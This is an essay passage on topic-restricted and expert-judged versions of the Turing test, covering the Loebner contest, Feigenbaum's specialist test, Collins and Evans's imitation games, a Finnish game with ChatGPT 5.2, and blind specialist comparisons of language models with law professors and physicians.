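In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner funded an annual contest based on Turing's original question. The organisers limited each conversation to one topic because no program could handle a free conversation (Discover, 1992). The yearly prize was $1,500, and Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could pass without the restriction.

The judges were ordinary members of the public, and the entrants chose their own topics. The first winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, offered "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a human. Judges can attribute an irrelevant reply to a sense of humour, just as they can attribute one to paranoia. According to lecture notes from the University of Rochester, joking replies in these contests fool lay judges especially easily because the public expects computers to be literal-minded.

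One of the human participants talked about Shakespeare, and at least one judge took this person for a program because the judge thought no human being would know that much about the subject. A Shakespeare scholar would have known that some people do. Because the organisers gave a specialist topic to judges who weren't specialists, expertise looked suspicious, and a program with the same knowledge could have seemed more human by showing less of it.

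Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design ruled out any useful result and that the technology wasn't ready for such a competition. His objection to the design was that judges had to keep to the topic and converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". After the first contest, Shieber and the winning programmer discussed which questions might expose the program, and every one they considered would have broken the rules. A judge who can't ask unexpected questions has to rely on how the prepared answers sound.

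Loebner replied that the contest's main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself. He said that philosophers and computer scientists had discussed the test for decades but nobody had taken steps to hold one, and that the contest raised important questions nobody had asked before. He cited the word "lessons" in the title of Shieber's article as proof in his favour.

Loebner had a point, since a philosopher would probably not have predicted that a judge would take someone for a machine for knowing too much about Shakespeare. His claim to have held the first formal Turing test is more doubtful, although none of Colby's judges had questioned PARRY while trying to identify a machine. And if organisers learn from a contest how to design a better one, they need to change the rules for the next. In 1995 the organisers removed the limit on topics and let judges ask trick questions or even type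 gibberish. This dealt with one of Shieber's objections, but the organisers had given up on topic-bound tests without trying one with expert judges.

### Feigenbaum's test for specialists

Twelve years after the first Loebner contest, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a topic-bound test with expert judges in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003). He had helped to create expert systems, programs like MYCIN with extensive knowledge of a narrow field. None of them could pass Turing's test, though some performed as well as the best human specialists. Feigenbaum wanted a version of the test in which this expertise would count.

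The organisers first choose at least three fields, and at most ten, from natural science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field the computer plays against a member of the US National Academies, the country's most prestigious scientific bodies, and another member from the same field is the judge. In astrophysics, for example, one astrophysicist questions another astrophysicist and a computer without knowing which is which. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, as one might with a colleague, and must then identify the human. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of members to get better statistics.

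The computer passes if, in one of three fields, the judge can't reliably tell it from the human. Feigenbaum based this on a challenge by the computer scientist Jim Gray to win the imitation game 30% of the time, which is also the rate Turing predicted for the year 2000. Feigenbaum's standard is different, because a machine could win 30% of its games in every field and still be easy to distinguish from a person.

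Under Feigenbaum's pass mark, a computer can pass because there were too few games for the judges to identify it reliably. Suppose each field has ten games and the judges must be right in at least nine to show that they aren't guessing. Judges who can identify the computer 75% of the time will reach nine only about one time in four. The chance of reaching nine in all three fields is about 1.5%, so the computer would pass more than 98% of the time even though specialists in every field could usually spot it. Feigenbaum didn't say how many games to play, and a strict test would need many more than ten.

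The organisers may also let the players use the jargon and set phrases of their field, so that a program can take part without mastering ordinary English. Feigenbaum set everyday knowledge aside for practical reasons. Turing's test covers the whole range of human concerns, and in 2003 passing it seemed to require an enormous store of knowledge, which people would have to enter largely by hand. Computer scientists knew much more about reasoning, so Feigenbaum proposed to test the quality of reasoning that "distinguishes the Einstein from you and me". He also thought that a science of intelligence should study one part of it at a time. A machine that matched Einstein at physics but could barely use ordinary language would fail Turing's test, and Feigenbaum thought this result would hide a great achievement.

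He still expected a program that did well on his test to owe most of its success to what it knew about its field. From his window at Stanford he could see the mathematics department, which contained some of the most powerful reasoners in the world, and the medical school. If he fell ill at his desk, he wrote, he would want to go to the medical school. Restricting the test to one field therefore reduces the amount of knowledge a program needs but raises the standard it has to reach.

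Language models have since overturned the practical part of this reasoning. In the same paper, Feigenbaum called for programs that would learn a field by reading its textbooks and draw a huge body of knowledge from the web. Models do something like this, though not in the form of the explicit facts and rules he had in mind. Everyday conversation is now among the things they do most convincingly, so a test no longer needs to leave it out to give a machine a chance.

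Judges in his test still have to decide which participant is human. He noted that a computer far more intelligent than any Academy member would be easy to identify, because it would offer sound theories and solutions that no person had yet reached. It would fail by being too good, just as Turing's machine would fail by doing sums too quickly. MYCIN's evaluators, by contrast, could have rated an unusually good prescription as acceptable.

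### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

Giving the judges much more time can also make the test harder without limiting the topic. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The losing side pays for a $20,000 donation, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

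Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview a computer and three humans for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four participants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three humans. This second requirement keeps the computer from passing just because the judges are trusting, since they would presumably trust the humans as well. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes a further rule requiring at least three such trials.

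Two hours would be enough to ask dozens of questions and follow up on the answers, as Turing's examiner does. But the judges could spend the time on small talk, and the rules don't require the humans to know any particular subject, so the computer can say it doesn't know something without giving itself away. The bet is therefore likely to test a machine's consistency over a long conversation much better than its knowledge of immunology.

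The bet is still open. Kurzweil didn't claim victory after Eugene Goostman's supposed pass in 2014 and, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), expected a long period of dubious claims. The language models that passed in San Diego haven't settled it either, since their longest games lasted 15 minutes. Forecasters favour Kurzweil. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus whether a computer would pass under the rules of the bet, and their combined estimate has reached 85%. A smaller group on Manifold put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 60%.

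### When a narrower topic helps

These cases suggest that limiting the topic makes a test more demanding if the judge chooses the questions and can recognise a good answer, and if the role being played doesn't excuse bad answers. The judges who talked to PC Therapist at the first Loebner contest had none of these advantages. The psychiatrists knew their subject, but those trying to identify the machine couldn't question it, and paranoia excused nearly every bad reply. In Turing's chess version, the judge could make any legal move and nothing excused a poor reply, but a weak player might not recognise one.

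MYCIN's evaluators are a partial exception because they didn't choose the cases. A physician who didn't know the program's methods chose them, deliberately looking for difficult and varied patients, which gave some of the same protection. The judge may not need to choose the questions, as long as someone independent of the machine's developers does. But only a judge in a live conversation can ask follow-up questions. Feigenbaum's proposal meets all three conditions, since an astrophysicist in the Academy can't plausibly claim to be bad at physics.

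The evidence for this rule is fairly thin, because the tests differed in many other ways and nobody changed one condition at a time. The best-supported part is the need for a role that doesn't excuse nonsensical replies. When Colby and Hilf tested the random version of PARRY, psychiatrists as a group couldn't tell which transcript came from the program. But those who rated thought disorder gave the program an average of 5.94 and the real patients 2.99. They had noticed that the program's replies made no sense, and took this for a symptom.

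## Imitation games between social groups

Feigenbaum wanted specialists to question a machine, but the same kind of test works with a human impostor. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) describe experiments they began at Cardiff University in 2004. A member of a social group questions two hidden people, a fellow member who answers honestly and an outsider who pretends to belong. For instance, a Christian judge might question a Christian and an atheist posing as one. If the judges can't tell who is who, the outsiders have learned to talk like members.

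More recently, researchers in Finland have given the outsider's part to language models. The earlier games with human impostors make those results easier to interpret because they show what gives a human outsider away.

### Talking about a practice and taking part in it

Collins and Evans use the games to study interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a practice as its members do, without being able to practise it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. In science, according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, this includes know-how that graduate students pick up during an apprenticeship in a research community and couldn't get from reading papers. People who can do the work can normally talk about it too. But a sports coach who never played the sport, or the manager of a physics project who never did that kind of physics, may have only interactional expertise.

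The idea grew out of an argument about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers couldn't be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth yet spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat on this point. He argued that a society of talking lions would not have chairs in its language as we do, because lions' knees don't bend like ours. But a talking lion cub raised among people would learn to recognise chairs and discuss them. An individual can learn about chairs from the talk of a community whose members sit down, even if the individual's own body can't.

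Collins and Evans turned this into the hypothesis that someone who has learned a field only through talk can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They admit that this is hard to prove or disprove, because someone who fails may not have spent enough time with the group, and someone who passes may have picked up some practical experience. Dreyfus and a fellow philosopher, Evan Selinger, objected that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back, which might be what she needed to learn a language.

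If the hypothesis is right, a language model's lack of a body needn't stop it from passing as a climber or a surgeon. Collins nevertheless thinks computers can't be intelligent, because they can't become members of a society. A model learns from what communities have written down rather than from years of conversation with them. An imitation game can show whether members of a community notice that difference, but not whether it matters for intelligence.

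### Colour, pitch and blindness

The first experiments, published in 2006, compared two groups of outsiders. According to Cardiff University's *Publications*, judges couldn't distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note just by hearing it, couldn't pass as people who have it. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to exposure. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, but few people have perfect pitch, so most of us hardly ever hear them discuss it.

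Using both groups makes the experiment more convincing. If only the colour-blind participants had taken part, their success might have meant that the game was too easy. The failure of the people without perfect pitch shows that judges could catch at least some impostors. Still, the difference in results doesn't prove that exposure was the reason, since the two abilities differ in other ways. For example, it may be easier to think of a revealing question about pitch than about colour.

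A reviewer in American Scientist objected that seeing colours is a normal capacity and shouldn't be called contributory expertise. The objection matters more for what one can conclude from the game than for the game itself, which tests only how people talk. Learning to talk about red and green in the course of ordinary life is nothing like learning to talk about immunology.

Collins and Evans also ran games with people who had been blind from a very early age. They doubted their own hypothesis and were looking for the point at which it failed, but the blind participants did surprisingly well. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes the two conditions. In one, a blind judge questioned a blind person and a sighted person pretending to be blind. In the other, a sighted judge questioned a sighted person and a blind person pretending to be sighted. The blind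 people were better at pretending, which again fits the explanation by exposure, since they live among sighted people and most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind.

One weakness is that the judges changed along with the impostors, so blind people may be better judges rather than better impostors. Arsal and colleagues also point out that some people played several parts, although the analysis treated their results as independent, and that some judges ask harder questions than others. In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once honestly and once posing as a member of the other group. Blind judges, sighted judges and sighted specialists who work with blind people then assessed the transcripts one at a time. Arsal and colleagues found further evidence that people can acquire this knowledge by spending time with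 a group. But their judges couldn't ask questions, which made the experiment more controlled but removed what makes the game demanding.

### A sociologist among physicists

The best-known result came from Collins himself, who had spent about a decade with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He found he could discuss their work with them although he couldn't do a calculation or help build the apparatus. Collins (2016) describes a test of this in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing one set was from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

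The organisers made this easier for Collins in several ways. They banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Most of these rules were sensible, because recognising a sociologist's prose doesn't show how well he understands physics. The ban on mathematics is harder to defend, since it excluded something that physicists know and Collins didn't. He has argued elsewhere that mathematics is less central to understanding physics than people suppose, partly because of what physicists told him when he asked how closely they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they read. Even if he is right, a judge who wanted to catch him would surely have started with mathematics. The nine judges also couldn't ask any questions of their own.

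Collins repeated the exercise in 2015, after he had become less involved in the field, and varied the judges. Nine people answered eight new questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work, and Collins himself. The judges scored each answer from one to four on how well its writer seemed to know the subject, for a maximum total of 32. The table shows the average marks.

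| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two physicists from other fields | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 |

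The specialists put Collins close to the real physicists and well above everyone else. The social scientists with no connection to the subject gave all four groups nearly the same mark. Physicists from other fields did little better as markers, and one of the two marked almost at random. With so few people, the exact figures don't mean much, but the pattern strongly supports using expert judges. It also suggests that their expertise has to be quite narrow, since a physics degree wasn't enough.

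Collins marked the answers too, and mistakenly thought the physicists had got a question about underground detectors wrong. He had answered that the main reason for building underground was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. Physicists had believed this ten years earlier, but had since found that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. Collins had missed the change because he was no longer talking to them. A language model that learned the field from older papers could make the same mistake, and only a judge who had kept up with the field would notice.

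### Climbers and programmers

In a pilot study, *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) replaced the human outsider with ChatGPT-4. Rock climbers could ask any question they thought would separate the machine from a fellow climber. The model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation but was unconvincing about bodily experience. Segersven and Mannila add, in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, that the model could supply the jargon and the facts, but the way it talked about fear and the discipline of training revealed that it was not a climber.

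The work of Collins and Evans gives reason to doubt that only climbers can talk properly about hanging off a cliff. Climbers talk about fear a great deal, and if blind people can learn to talk like the sighted, someone who has never climbed might learn to talk about falling. The climbers may have found a weakness in one model rather than a permanent limit. ChatGPT-4 was already old when the study appeared, and judges in San Diego who asked newer models about human experiences were among the least successful at telling them from humans.

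Segersven and Mannila also describe a game among professional programmers in which a judge asked what the players did when they got stuck. The model listed sensible steps, such as checking the error messages and reading the documentation. The human said it depended on the problem, and that the last resort was a colleague who might know about the topic. The judge chose correctly, finding it more convincing that the human treated problems as varied and noticing that the model's answer, with all its commas, read like a list. Segersven and Mannila present the exchange as an example of a judge using experience of programming, but a judge without that experience could also have noticed the list-like style.

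### Finland, May 2026

*Cultural Competence in Context* reports a game with a much larger group, the Finns. Otto Segersven, who had also led the climbing study, and Pentti Henttonen predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, even though other models had passed in English in the United States. Models have far less text to learn from in Finnish than in English. Spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language, so published text may be a poor guide to how people chat. In an earlier game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

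The 36 participants came from a Tampere University database and played online, each acting simultaneously as a judge and as a comparison human. A judge's question went to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared together. The judge then chose the answer they thought was the human's, rated their confidence from one to four and gave a reason. Judges had to do this at least three times before their final verdict, and they asked about five questions on average. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

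Segersven and Henttonen briefly described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write its own persona prompt. The persona was a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who should seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful, and who could forget things, dodge questions and be a little sarcastic. This is close to the character that Jones and Bergen wrote by hand. ChatGPT 5.2 could apparently work out for itself how to seem human, which Bergen had thought models might be unable to do, though its training data may have included descriptions of successful personas. Segersven and Henttonen added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a superficial clue but probably also helped the model.

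In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, which here means that they gave the lowest confidence rating. Researchers usually score these games with the identification ratio, which subtracts the wrong verdicts from the right ones and divides by the total:

(17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) = 1/36 ≈ 0.03

A ratio of 1 would mean that every judge was right, and guessing would produce a ratio of 0. The model passed by the standard that Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance, although 36 verdicts are too few to rule out that the judges had a modest ability to identify the model.

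Judges can behave very differently and still produce a ratio near zero. Most of the physicists who read Collins's answers said they couldn't tell. Nearly all the Finnish judges had at least some confidence in their choice, but about half of them were wrong.

### Why the slang misled them

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 verdicts that judges gave after individual questions by what each judge had relied on.

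| What the judge relied on | Number of verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

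Judges who based their verdicts on language did worse than chance, with about 20 more wrong verdicts than right ones. The other 120 verdicts included about 16 more right than wrong. The worst clue was colloquial Finnish. Judges mentioned it in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human, and of these verdicts 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

The researchers illustrate the problem with an exchange in which the judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player, writing in relaxed spoken Finnish with a comma missing, said not to stress so much about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first answer because of its style and ignored how much more specific the second was.

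Questions about personal experience worked only slightly better, with a ratio of 0.14, or about ten more right verdicts than wrong ones out of 73. Judges who used this approach at least once were also less confident in their final verdict. The categories are a little uncertain, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 69 of the 178 verdicts. Judges also chose their own strategies, so those who asked about memories may have been better judges anyway. But these weaknesses are far too small to explain away the result for colloquial language.

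In earlier games with human impostors, language had consistently been the most accurate clue, because outsiders gave themselves away by getting the local way of talking slightly wrong. The Finnish judges knew their language as well as anyone could, but the same clue led them to the wrong player because the model could reproduce colloquial Finnish well enough for a short chat.

Belonging to the group therefore helps a judge only if the judge uses knowledge that the imitator lacks. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that judges also need realistic expectations of AI. Such expectations would have stopped the judges from trusting slang, but wouldn't by themselves have given them better questions to ask. To test what a model knows, it is more useful to make judges ignore style and question the content of the answers, as the physicists had to do with Collins.

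Being Finnish is also a very broad topic. The judges could ask about anything, and the question about one's ten-year-old self would have worked equally well in San Diego. None of the five strategies was specifically about knowledge of Finland. The experiment was in effect a general Turing test in Finnish, and it shows that a less common language and a shared culture don't make such a test much harder for a recent model. We can infer little from it about how the same model would do with climbers, let alone physicists. The climbing study can't fill that gap, because it used a much older model.

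### Fluent talk and the ability to act

Even a perfect score in an imitation game shows only that the imitator can talk like a member of the group. Collins could pass as a physicist without being able to help build a detector, and a model that convinced every climber might still not know how to hold a rope. Collins and Evans accept this, and use "understanding" to mean what shows up in conversation. They say that nobody can learn a practice from conversation alone.

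Segersven and Henttonen reply that critics such as Searle and Block underestimate how much competence fluent conversation requires. To pass as a member of a group, a person usually needs knowledge that comes only from long participation, much of it hard to put into words.

Collins's 2000 argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, supports them. Collins was defending a scientist who wanted more research on noise before the project built its large detectors, with arms four kilometres long. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise far enough and that the longer arms would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the instrument that the large detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring new sources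 of noise, though he thought they would be merely technical. To think of that question, Collins had to understand why Barish's argument seemed decisive and what it left out, which he couldn't have done just by knowing the jargon.

This is a good reply to the claim that talk is always superficial, but it applies only to talk of this kind. The Finnish judges asked for nothing similar, so the model's success with them isn't evidence that it could have found the flaw in Barish's argument. The reply also doesn't account for a difference between people and models. A person who talks like an insider has most likely spent years among insiders. A model gets its fluency from text, so its fluency is weaker evidence that it has learned everything else a person would have learned in those years.

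Some of what insiders know may never be written down. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves he believed he had detected. To an outsider it looked like a possible Nobel Prize. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility in the field. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn which papers to take seriously through conversation in small, closed groups, and that language models can't currently reach this knowledge. The Weber case is no longer a good test of this claim, because Collins has published the story and a model may have been trained on it. A judge would have to ask about a paper that specialists dismiss today but haven't yet criticised in writing.

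## Language models compared blind with specialists, by specialists

The physicists who marked Collins's answers read them in writing and never talked to him. Specialists judged MYCIN's prescriptions in the same way in the 1970s, and researchers now use the method on language models. These comparisons are the best evidence so far of how models do with judges who know the topic. But researchers have asked the judges three different questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The questions are which answer comes from the real expert, which answer is better, and whether the work is good enough to use.

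### Which answer is Dennett's?

In 2023 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues reported an experiment with Daniel Dennett, who had defended the Turing test as a quick probe of intelligence. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on Dennett's works, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They collected four answers per question from the model, without selecting the best ones. For each question, judges saw all five answers and tried to identify Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

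| Judges | Number | Picked Dennett's answer from five | Estimate for a choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 81% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% | 79% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | 24% | 56% |
| Guessing | – | 20% | 50% |

The researchers had expected the experts to score 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

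The experts picked Dennett's answer from a set of five 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for a choice between two answers. It uses a standard rule that gives each answer a weight and assumes that judges choose answers in proportion to their weights. If each of the model's four answers has a weight of 1, Dennett's needs a weight of about 4.2 to be chosen 51% of the time, since 4.2 / (4.2 + 4) ≈ 0.51. Against a single answer from the model, it would be chosen 4.2 / 5.2, or about 81%, of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

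The Dennett experts did only slightly better than the blog readers. General familiarity with philosophy seems to have been enough to rule out many of the model's answers, and knowing Dennett's books in detail added little. The ordinary participants, who had neither kind of knowledge, scored close to chance. In Collins's physics test, by contrast, a degree in a different branch of physics hardly helped.

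GPT-3 is now old, and a current model would probably be harder to tell from Dennett, but it isn't obvious what a better score would mean. An expert could choose wrongly because the model reproduced Dennett's view well, or because Dennett gave an answer unusual for him. A model could also write better philosophy than Dennett and still be identified, since the judges were looking for his answer and not the best one.

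Judges have had trouble on other subjects too. They succeeded less than 75% of the time when they tried to detect machine-written moral justifications. In a 2025 psychotherapy study by Hatch and colleagues, members of the public read replies by therapists and by ChatGPT to descriptions of couples' problems. They could seldom tell which were which, and they tended to rate ChatGPT's replies more highly. But like the lay readers who took ChatGPT's poems for the work of famous poets, they showed what appeals to people without training. A therapist might have objected to a warm, well-organised reply that took one partner's side.

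### Which answer would a law professor give a student?

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used specialists as judges but did not ask them to identify the machine. Sixteen professors of contract law, from 14 US law schools, wrote questions of the kind that students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose 40 of them. In one, a person promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz Island, then shouts through a bullhorn that the offer is off when the swimmers are halfway there. The question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

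Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM runs largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro but could also consult the casebook that all the professors taught from. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and had to choose the one they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed.

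The professors made 2,918 comparisons. When comparing a colleague's answer with a model's, they preferred the model's about 75% of the time, and each of the 16 did so at least 56% of the time. The professors' own win rates against the models ranged from 3% to 51%, so the best professor was roughly level with the models. This spread also serves as a positive control, because judges who clicked at random would not have produced it.

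The judges could also flag an answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12% of the professors'. The professors again differed widely, with rates from 1% to almost 40%. The judges flagged Gemini's answers less often than the average professor's, but no less often than those of the professor with the lowest rate.

These results are impressive for models that were already about a year old when the paper appeared. The professors, though, had instructions to avoid research where they could and to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer. That is sensible for a study of tutoring, since real office hours can be like that. But the models only beat the professors' quick replies, which doesn't show that Gemini knows more contract law than a professor.

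Length probably helped the models as well, since it was the feature of an answer that best predicted a win. Salinas and colleagues told the models to write between 50 and 108 words, the range of the middle half of the sample answers that the professors had supplied with their questions. About a quarter of those samples were therefore shorter than the models' minimum. The researchers checked whether length and six other features of the writing could explain the preference for the models, and the models won more often than those features predicted. But the measures only count things like words and question marks, so the rest of the preference could be due to better law or to a kind of polish that the counts don't capture.

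Salinas and colleagues present the study as a test of judgement in a field where many questions have no single right answer. It looks more like an ordinary test of knowledge from the professors' labels, which mark 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer and at most ten as unclear because the legal standard was vague or the authorities were missing or in conflict. The models did about equally well on every type of question, including hypothetical cases like the swimming race, which a system can't answer just by recalling what a court decided. So memory of the casebook doesn't seem to explain the result. Access to the casebook didn't help either, since NotebookLM, which had it, usually lost to Gemini even on questions that the book answers.

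### Which answer does a physician trust?

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mainly used 620 questions that US physicians had typed into the AI tool OpenEvidence during a week in June 2026. The judges, 149 practising physicians, compared anonymous answers to questions from their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The judges rated them on accuracy, usefulness in care, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

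The specialists compared only answers written by machines, so we can't tell from the study whether these systems do better than a doctor. OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities. On accuracy, the share of comparisons it won was 25 percentage points higher than the share it lost. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21 points lower than its share of losses.

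OpenEvidence's lead calls for caution because the company supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers who planned and analysed the study have no ties to it. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the evaluation, and about half already had OpenEvidence accounts. The lead was smaller among physicians without accounts. It was also smaller on questions from HealthBench, an independent set, where the margin on accuracy fell to 14 points.

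Feng and colleagues also discuss an earlier study that reached the opposite conclusion. Its 12 physicians, all from one institution, rated general-purpose tools above specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several qualities. The questions in that study came from an organisation's ChatGPT service. In both studies, the higher-rated tools were the kind that physicians had originally used to ask the questions. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, but people learn what to ask a particular tool, so questions collected from its users may suit it better than they suit its rivals.

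Length mattered here too, as every system came out ahead on accuracy in the comparisons where its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's answers were the shorter ones 83% of the time. Any extra correct information in a longer answer should count as completeness rather than accuracy, so the judges may be treating thoroughness as a sign that the facts are right.

### Replacing the specialists with models

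Specialists are expensive, so both groups of researchers tried using language models as judges. They came to nearly opposite conclusions.

Salinas and colleagues tested Llama-4 Maverick, a Meta model, as a judge on pairs of answers that the professors had already compared. It agreed with the majority of the other professors about as often as the most typical professor did. They then used it for another 42,652 comparisons involving newer systems. It ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first.

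Feng and colleagues gave the three general-purpose models the same comparisons that the physicians had made. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on how to rank the others. The table gives the correlation between each judge's rankings and the physicians', where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Four systems make six pairs, or 30 over the five qualities. The last column gives the number of pairs that each judge put in the same order as the physicians, calculated from the correlation assuming no ties. Random rankings would match about 15.

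| Judge | Average correlation with physicians | Pairs in the same order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Several models combined | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

GPT-5.5 did worst largely because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. Combining several models didn't fix the problem. The models' preferences were also more extreme than the physicians'.

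The two results do not necessarily conflict. Many of the law comparisons were between a professor's answer and a model's, and the professors usually preferred the model's. A judge that always chose the model's answer, without reading either, would have agreed with most of those majorities. The physicians were comparing four machines, some of them very close in quality, so no such simple rule was available. A model may therefore be an adequate judge when the gap in quality is wide but a poor one when it is narrow. That limits its value, because a test most needs good judges when the machine and the specialist are about equally good.

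### How much specialists agree with each other

MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed about the right drug, and recent specialists don't agree much better. When two physicians in the clinical study rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-step scale between 74% and 77% of the time, depending on the quality they were rating. Feng and colleagues counted this as agreement, but two people choosing steps at random would be that close 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible combinations).

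The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for ease of checking. They describe the higher range as moderate to high, which seems to overstate the agreement.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the law professors shared a professional standard, because they agreed with each other more than the minimum that their general preference for the models required. This is a weak argument. The minimum is a mathematical floor, and agreement can't fall below it however the judges behave. A better baseline is a pair of judges who each prefer Gemini's answer 76% of the time, independently of each other. They would agree in

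0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

of cases. The professors agreed in about 65% of cases on legal doctrine and hypothetical cases, 68% on questions about particular cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Except on policy, that is barely more than two independent judges with the same general leaning would manage.

The study also found that professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over a model's when the other judges had liked that answer too. This is better evidence for a shared standard, because it shows that the professors recognised some of the same strengths, even if any one choice was noisy.

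When agreement is low, one specialist's preference between two decent answers is very weak evidence of which is better, and a study with three or four expert judges could easily come out differently with another three or four. Averages over many judges are more trustworthy because individual tastes partly cancel out. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judges lack skill, since even perfect judges will disagree when two answers are equally good.

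### Is the work good enough to use?

A judge who has to choose between two answers will pick one even if both are useless. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, applied a harder test to its own work by asking whether the result would be acceptable from an employee.

In the first round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch staff then scored the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

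In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and their work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected.

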